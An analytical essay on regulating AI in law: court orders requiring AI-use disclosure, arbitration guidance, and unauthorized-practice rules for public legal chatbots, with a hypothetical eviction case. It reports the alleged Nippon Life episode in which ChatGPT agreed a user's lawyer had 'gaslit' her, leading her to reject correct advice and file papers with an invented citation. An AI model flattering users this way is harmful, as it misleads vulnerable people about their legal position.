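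Grossman also predicted in 2024 that fake citations would disappear as lawyers learned AI's limits, leaving courts with the larger problem of fabricated evidence. Fake citations have not disappeared so far. Two years later, Yeary wrote about the "accelerated frequency" of hallucinations in court filings and called modest fines wholly insufficient. This supports the judges' case for acting, but it doesn't show that their orders work. Nobody seems to have compared the rate of fake citations in courts with and without such orders.

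A duty to check citations is the easiest requirement to defend because it addresses the error that harms the court and the other side. A bare statement that a lawyer used AI becomes less useful to a judge each year as more filings include it, and once most do, it will no longer help her find the risky ones. Disclosure also depends on what counts as AI, and UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI. A duty to verify every citation, such as the one Holland & Knight finds in California's new statute, avoids this problem because it applies however the lawyer found the case.

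Yeary advises lawyers to read their opponents' certificates carefully, because a certificate can provide material for challenging a filing and asking for sanctions. Judges may not have intended disclosure to have this effect. It may expose careless work, but it may also give honest lawyers another reason to do what Grossman predicted and avoid AI.

### The challenge in Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition

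In her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025), Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign, and if they used AI, each must certify that a person reviewed the AI-drafted language for accuracy and that all the citations are to real authorities. If the certificate is missing, Wang may strike the filing without considering its substance, though the party can correct it and file again. In 2026 a plaintiff in Colorado argued that a judge has no power to require disclosure of AI use.

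Hessert, the plaintiff, asked Wang to set the order aside. He argued that it compelled him to speak in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, and encroached on work product. He also accused the court of legislating from the bench. On April 17 she denied the request. In the passage of her ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), she called his arguments "without merit" and gave no other reasons.

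Eugene Volokh, the law professor whose blog carried the ruling, noted that courts already make lawyers certify the length of their briefs and disclose who paid for certain outside submissions, and that such rules generally do not face First Amendment scrutiny. He thought an order to express a particular viewpoint might be different, but considered a requirement to disclose AI use "eminently permissible."

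The comparison is convincing on free speech. But the ruling carries little weight as precedent, because Wang was judging a challenge to her own order and a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. The ruling also does not address Grossman's objection about prompts, since Wang's order does not require anyone to keep or reveal them.

Wang's order includes a sample certificate for lawyers who used ChatGPT, in which they also certify that their client knew of the use and consented to it. The order does not require this statement and presents the sample only as an illustration. The ABA opinion does not require consent for every use of AI either. But a busy lawyer who copies the sample will be telling a federal judge that her client consented, so she needs to have obtained that consent.

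Ma does not appear to have publicly supported or opposed standing orders on AI. Her views can only be inferred from her other work, which points in both directions. If existing duties largely cover AI, as she and Nay wrote, a new certificate adds little, and Johnston's reminder should be enough. But their demonstration labeled every message as human or AI, which suggests that she sees value in telling readers where a text came from. She and Hutcheson designed software to make lawyers more open with their clients, but they did not extend the idea to courts. A version that recorded which tools a firm's lawyers had used could help them fill in a certificate like Wang's, though the other side might ask to see that record.

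### Disclosure in arbitration

Ma has a more official role in arbitration, where parties take a dispute to private decision-makers instead of a court. She co-chairs the ICC's task force on AI in dispute resolution with the practitioners Greg Falkof and Emily Hay. ICC's *Commission on Arbitration and ADR* describes the task force's aim as giving practical guidance to arbitrators and parties while protecting the fundamental principles of international dispute resolution.

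The task force's first meeting was scheduled for October 2025. By July 31, 2026, it had launched a survey on how people use AI in arbitration and their concerns about it, according to *AI in Arbitration* (2026) by the law firm CMS. CMS presumed that the answers would inform any guidance on disclosure, AI-generated evidence and the limits of AI in arbitrators' decisions. The task force does not seem to have published results or guidance since. Any recommendations will be the group's and may differ from what Ma would have written alone.

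Other arbitration bodies have moved faster. In March 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division told arbitrators to disclose their use of AI when it materially affects the process or their reasoning, according to HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025). The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators published guidelines the same year. A&O Shearman's *Artificial Intelligence in International Arbitration* says they require disclosure where AI may affect evidence or outcomes, while Law360's *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends* stresses that they are flexible about disclosure by the parties.

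The ICC's new arbitration rules, in force since June 1, 2026, do not mention AI. Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* argues that they still govern its use, because Article 46 requires arbitrators to make every effort to produce an enforceable award, and relying on unchecked AI output puts the award at risk. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, for example, a Québec court set aside an award because the arbitrator's reasoning rested on authorities that an AI tool had invented. The piece concedes that a careful reader might call Article 46 boilerplate, too general to create a duty to verify AI output.

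Its proposal on disclosure is more useful. The ICC already lets arbitrators use a secretary for research and some drafting but not for deciding the case, and the article proposes the same limits for software. An arbitrator would not have to disclose using AI to search, translate or check that a citation exists. She would have to disclose AI-written summaries of the record or memoranda on the law, verify them against the sources and review the material herself. She could never let AI weigh the evidence or supply the reasoning, even if both parties agreed.

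These categories would tell the parties more than a certificate that says only "AI was used," but they are harder to apply than they look. As the article acknowledges, a research tool can find a case and summarize it in answer to the same question. The article would then require disclosure of the summary but not the search. A summary can also shape a decision by what it leaves out, and an arbitrator may not notice the omission unless she also reads the record.

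## How should AI tools that give legal help to the public be governed?

Low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems, such as evictions, debts and custody disputes. That figure comes from *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), the latest survey by the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid groups. Of those who had not sought legal help for a problem, 46% gave cost as a reason.

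Many people now ask chatbots for legal help. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. Some tools have a narrower purpose. In New York, for example, a nonprofit and the software company Josef built Roxanne, a chatbot that helps tenants get repairs.

These tools may break the rules against the unauthorized practice of law, which reserve certain legal services for licensed lawyers. The usual test separates legal information from legal advice. *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a paper from the National Center for State Courts, describes information as general, while advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends what to do. People often use a chatbot to describe their situation and ask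 for a recommendation, and it is likely to cross that line whenever they do.

The rules vary by state. Alaska's rule covers only people who pose as attorneys, while in Georgia no person or corporation except a licensed attorney may give legal advice. Texas can punish a violation with two to ten years in prison. Prosecutions are rare, and lawyers report many of the alleged violations, often when no customer has complained. But lawyers and bar associations can sue, so a company that offers a tool nationwide has to guess at its risk in each state.

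### What Ma has said about legal help for the public

Ma does not appear to have said publicly whether states should change these rules or test AI tools in regulatory sandboxes, which let companies offer otherwise forbidden services under supervision. Her relevant remarks are about trust and tool design.

Quoting from memory in her interview with Seyfarth, Ma said that around 2017 Babylon Health told consumers its software could diagnose illness with about 93% accuracy, against 85% for a physician with 35 years of experience. The claim made her ask whether accuracy is all that matters. If a medical AI gave her a diagnosis, she said, she would need a second opinion and would wonder how to react. She saw the same question coming up again with legal AI.

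An accuracy rate doesn't tell a patient whether the one answer they received is among the 7% that are wrong. A better tool would also show how likely each answer is to be right, and about nine in ten of the answers it labeled 90% certain would be right. But accuracy matters more for people without lawyers than Ma's example suggests, because they may have nobody to ask for a second opinion. She has also encouraged software vendors to help users notice when an answer seems "off", according to Josef. A tenant reading about eviction law for the first time probably won't notice, though a company's lawyer may.

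When Seyfarth's host asked how generative AI could improve access to justice, Ma suggested using it for intake, the first conversation between a legal aid office and a person seeking help. She said that people in distress often do not know what to ask and find it easier to talk than to fill in a blank text box. She proposed a phone line where a voice AI would listen to the caller and give the intake lawyer a transcript and a list of issues. Her lab has since begun building something similar for Stanford's Immigrants' Rights Clinic. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* (2025), people will be able to call or text in their preferred language, and the software will screen them so attorneys can focus on legal work.

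This design largely avoids the problem of unauthorized practice, because the software collects facts and a lawyer gives the advice. It does little for callers whose cases no lawyer can take.

Ma's published work comes closest to addressing unauthorized practice rules in *Generative AI Legal Landscape 2024*, a white paper for entrepreneurs that she wrote with Aparna Sinha and two others. They counted about $700 million in startup funding since early 2023 and described technical remedies for inaccuracy, such as having a model retrieve documents before it answers. They thought the legal industry's structure would be harder to change. Lawyers who bill by the hour have less reason to save time, legal work is poorly standardized, and established companies control much of the data. The paper advised founders to work with those companies instead of competing with them. Stanford Law School's summary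 of the paper, *A View into the Generative AI Legal Landscape 2024*, lists access to legal services as a possible opportunity but warns of "structural challenges" from unauthorized practice rules. The summary treats the rules as a business obstacle and leaves open whether they are justified.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a colleague of Ma's who co-directs Stanford's center on the legal profession, has gone further. She told Stanford Law School that "we're going to have to relax the rules" if technology is to improve access to justice. Ma's lab is joining Engstrom's center in a project that will examine, among other things, how far regulators will allow AI to do work reserved for lawyers. Joining the project does not mean that Ma agrees with Engstrom.

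### The case for keeping the rules

In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused a brief signed by an unlicensed agent. It said the licensing law protected the client from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", in a passage Kalish quotes. Bar associations later pushed to extend such laws beyond the courtroom, which also protected lawyers from competition. That history is a reason to be suspicious of these laws, but they can serve lawyers' interests and still protect clients.

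Even some reformers accept the main argument for the rules. In *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants*, Bonardi and Branting (2024) want to exempt tested tools but note that bad advice is most dangerous for people without lawyers, who have no professional to correct it. A license requirement acts before the harm occurs, which matters because a family that has lost its home cannot recover it by complaining about a chatbot, and may never learn that the chatbot was wrong. Lawyers also owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality and can lose their licenses. The NCSC paper, which favors reform, acknowledges that few AI legal tools have been rigorously studied and that many launched with little evidence of testing.

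The pending case that Kalish describes shows how a chatbot's advice can be worse than none. The insurer Nippon Life alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and that her lawyer told her a year later that she could not reopen it. She allegedly gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had, and she fired her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 filings, which included an invented citation. If this is true, the chatbot persuaded her to reject correct advice she already had from a lawyer.

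Nippon is suing OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, partly for practicing law without a license. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a tool that advances access to justice and argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to abet an abuse of the courts. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its product. It also cites a 2026 paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay, Ma's co-author on supervisory AI agents, find that AI agents show some of the behavior that courts treat as signs of intent.

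New York Senate Bill 7263 would let people sue a company whose chatbot gave substantive advice that would count as unauthorized practice if it came from a human, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Disclosing that the chatbot is not human would not be a defense. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Bloomberg Government's commentary *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts the need to stop chatbots from posing as lawyers but objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and practice begins. That uncertainty could also lead companies to block useful general information.

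### Exempting, certifying or testing AI tools

Texas exempts legal software that clearly states it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. After a dispute with the company LegalZoom, North Carolina exempted websites that fill in legal forms on the stricter condition that a local attorney reviews every blank template. That works for forms because an attorney can read each version in advance, but nobody can review a chatbot's answers in advance when it writes a new one for every question.

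The NCSC paper therefore proposes testing. Companies that market AI legal tools would register each year, disclose that no attorney provides the service, regularly check their tools' accuracy, protect users' data and give users a way to report errors. They could not disclaim liability. The draft does not cover general-purpose chatbots. Read literally, it applies neither the new duties nor the new protection to ChatGPT, so it does not resolve the question in Nippon's lawsuit.

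This is a large gap. According to Thomson Reuters, general-purpose models now routinely outperform well-funded legal chatbots for common needs such as understanding a procedure or preparing for a hearing. A state could certify a small company's housing tool while most tenants kept using ChatGPT.

Bonardi and Branting would certify tools one capability at a time. A tool that passed a public test on calculating deadlines, for example, would be exempt for that task. The regulator, or a certifier it appointed, would set the passing score. Bonardi and Branting acknowledge that the plan needs many test sets and that the test questions may already be in a model's training data. Certification would answer Babylon's question about accuracy but not Ma's question about how far to trust a particular answer.

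Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox in 2020 to test, under supervision, legal services that would otherwise break its rules, and required participants to report data on harm to consumers. A five-year review found benefits for many people and little evidence of harm. But according to NCSC, no participant had used advanced generative AI to provide services as of August 2025, so the results offer little evidence about today's chatbots. Nearly 30 participants were expected to leave after Utah tightened its requirements. Time limits on sandboxes can also discourage investors, and courts may lack the staff to supervise participants.

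### Relying on consumer protection law

Maya Markovich leads the Justice Technology Association, whose members build legal tools for the public and would benefit from lighter regulation. In *Scaling Justice*, Markovich (2025) argued that regulators should have to show with data that a tool causes harm before they restrict it. She cited LSC's 92% figure as a share of low-income people when it is a share of their problems, but her point about the size of the need still stands.

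In *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services* (2026), Ma proposes keeping the rules against unauthorized practice of law for people who represent others in court and applying the law on fraud, negligence and false advertising to software. Similarly, NCSC's most permissive option would punish only people who pose as lawyers, much as Alaska does.

Markovich's best example is the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the settlement but refused to endorse California's claim that the company had practiced law without a license. He doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a system was accurate or honestly advertised.

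Ma is less persuasive when she relies on an Oregon court's remark that an AI program "is not, itself, a lawyer". She infers that software cannot engage in unauthorized practice, but the rules against it apply to those who are not lawyers. A better argument would be that a program is not a legal person, though the company behind it could still face a claim.

Consumer law also works better against false advertising than against a wrong answer from an honestly labeled tool. A tenant harmed by such an answer might have to sue for negligence, which would probably require a lawyer she cannot afford. Regulators also cannot meet Markovich's demand for data if companies do not have to collect any. A sensible compromise would let companies offer legal tools without first proving them harmless, but require them to test the tools and report errors and outcomes. Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots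 should have to report too once many people use the chatbots for legal help.

### A tenant with an eviction notice

Ma's model of monitoring, alerts and referral to a lawyer can be applied to public chatbots, though she has not said how one should handle an eviction case.

Suppose Joan Pruitt finds a three-day notice on her door demanding $2,400 in rent. She has paid $1,000 of it and has a receipt. She asks a housing chatbot whether she has to leave by Friday. The chatbot can explain that the notice is not a court order and that her landlord generally has to sue before anyone can remove her. The monitor holds the part of the answer about whether her receipt defeats the notice, because that depends on her facts, and sends a lawyer the notice, the receipt and a short summary.

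This would protect Pruitt from two serious mistakes. The chatbot might wrongly tell her to move out, or it might assure her that the receipt settles the matter, leading her to ignore the lawsuit and lose by default. Ma and Nay's demonstration would have missed both mistakes, because it called in a lawyer only for questions outside the chatbot's subject. A monitor for tenants would also have to react to deadlines, court papers and the risk of losing a home.

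At a law firm, the alert goes to a lawyer the firm already employs. Pruitt's alert would probably go to legal aid, and the groups LSC funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask them for help. Students at Stanford Legal Design Lab explored an AI intake agent for a legal aid group in Southern California. The lab reports that the group assisted over 1,200 households with housing problems in the first half of 2024 and still could not serve everyone. Faster intake saves staff time, but it may also bring in more people than the lawyers can help.

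If the chatbot served 1,000 tenants a week and referred 20% of them to a lawyer for half an hour each, it would need 100 hours of lawyers' time a week, or two to three full-time lawyers. With only one lawyer, the operator would have to refer fewer cases or make people wait. Which answers a human checked would then depend on how many lawyers were available, even if the unchecked answers were risky.

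If no lawyer replies before Pruitt's deadline and the chatbot has withheld its answer, she could lose the home the referral was meant to protect. The chatbot should at least give her the general steps, help her find the court's form for answering a lawsuit and direct her to the court's self-help staff. Colorado's policy of not prosecuting certain AI tools, which Markovich praises, also lists a lawyer in the loop among its guiding principles, so it could run into the same shortage of lawyers.

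Trained people who are not lawyers could take some of the referrals. Arizona, Minnesota, Oregon and Utah license paraprofessionals for limited legal work, and Alaska and Arizona authorize community justice workers. In many other states, such a person could not lawfully tell Pruitt whether her receipt defeats the notice. Unless legal aid gets many more lawyers, Ma's model would work for tenants like her only in states that have relaxed their rules for people who are not lawyers, regardless of their rules for software.
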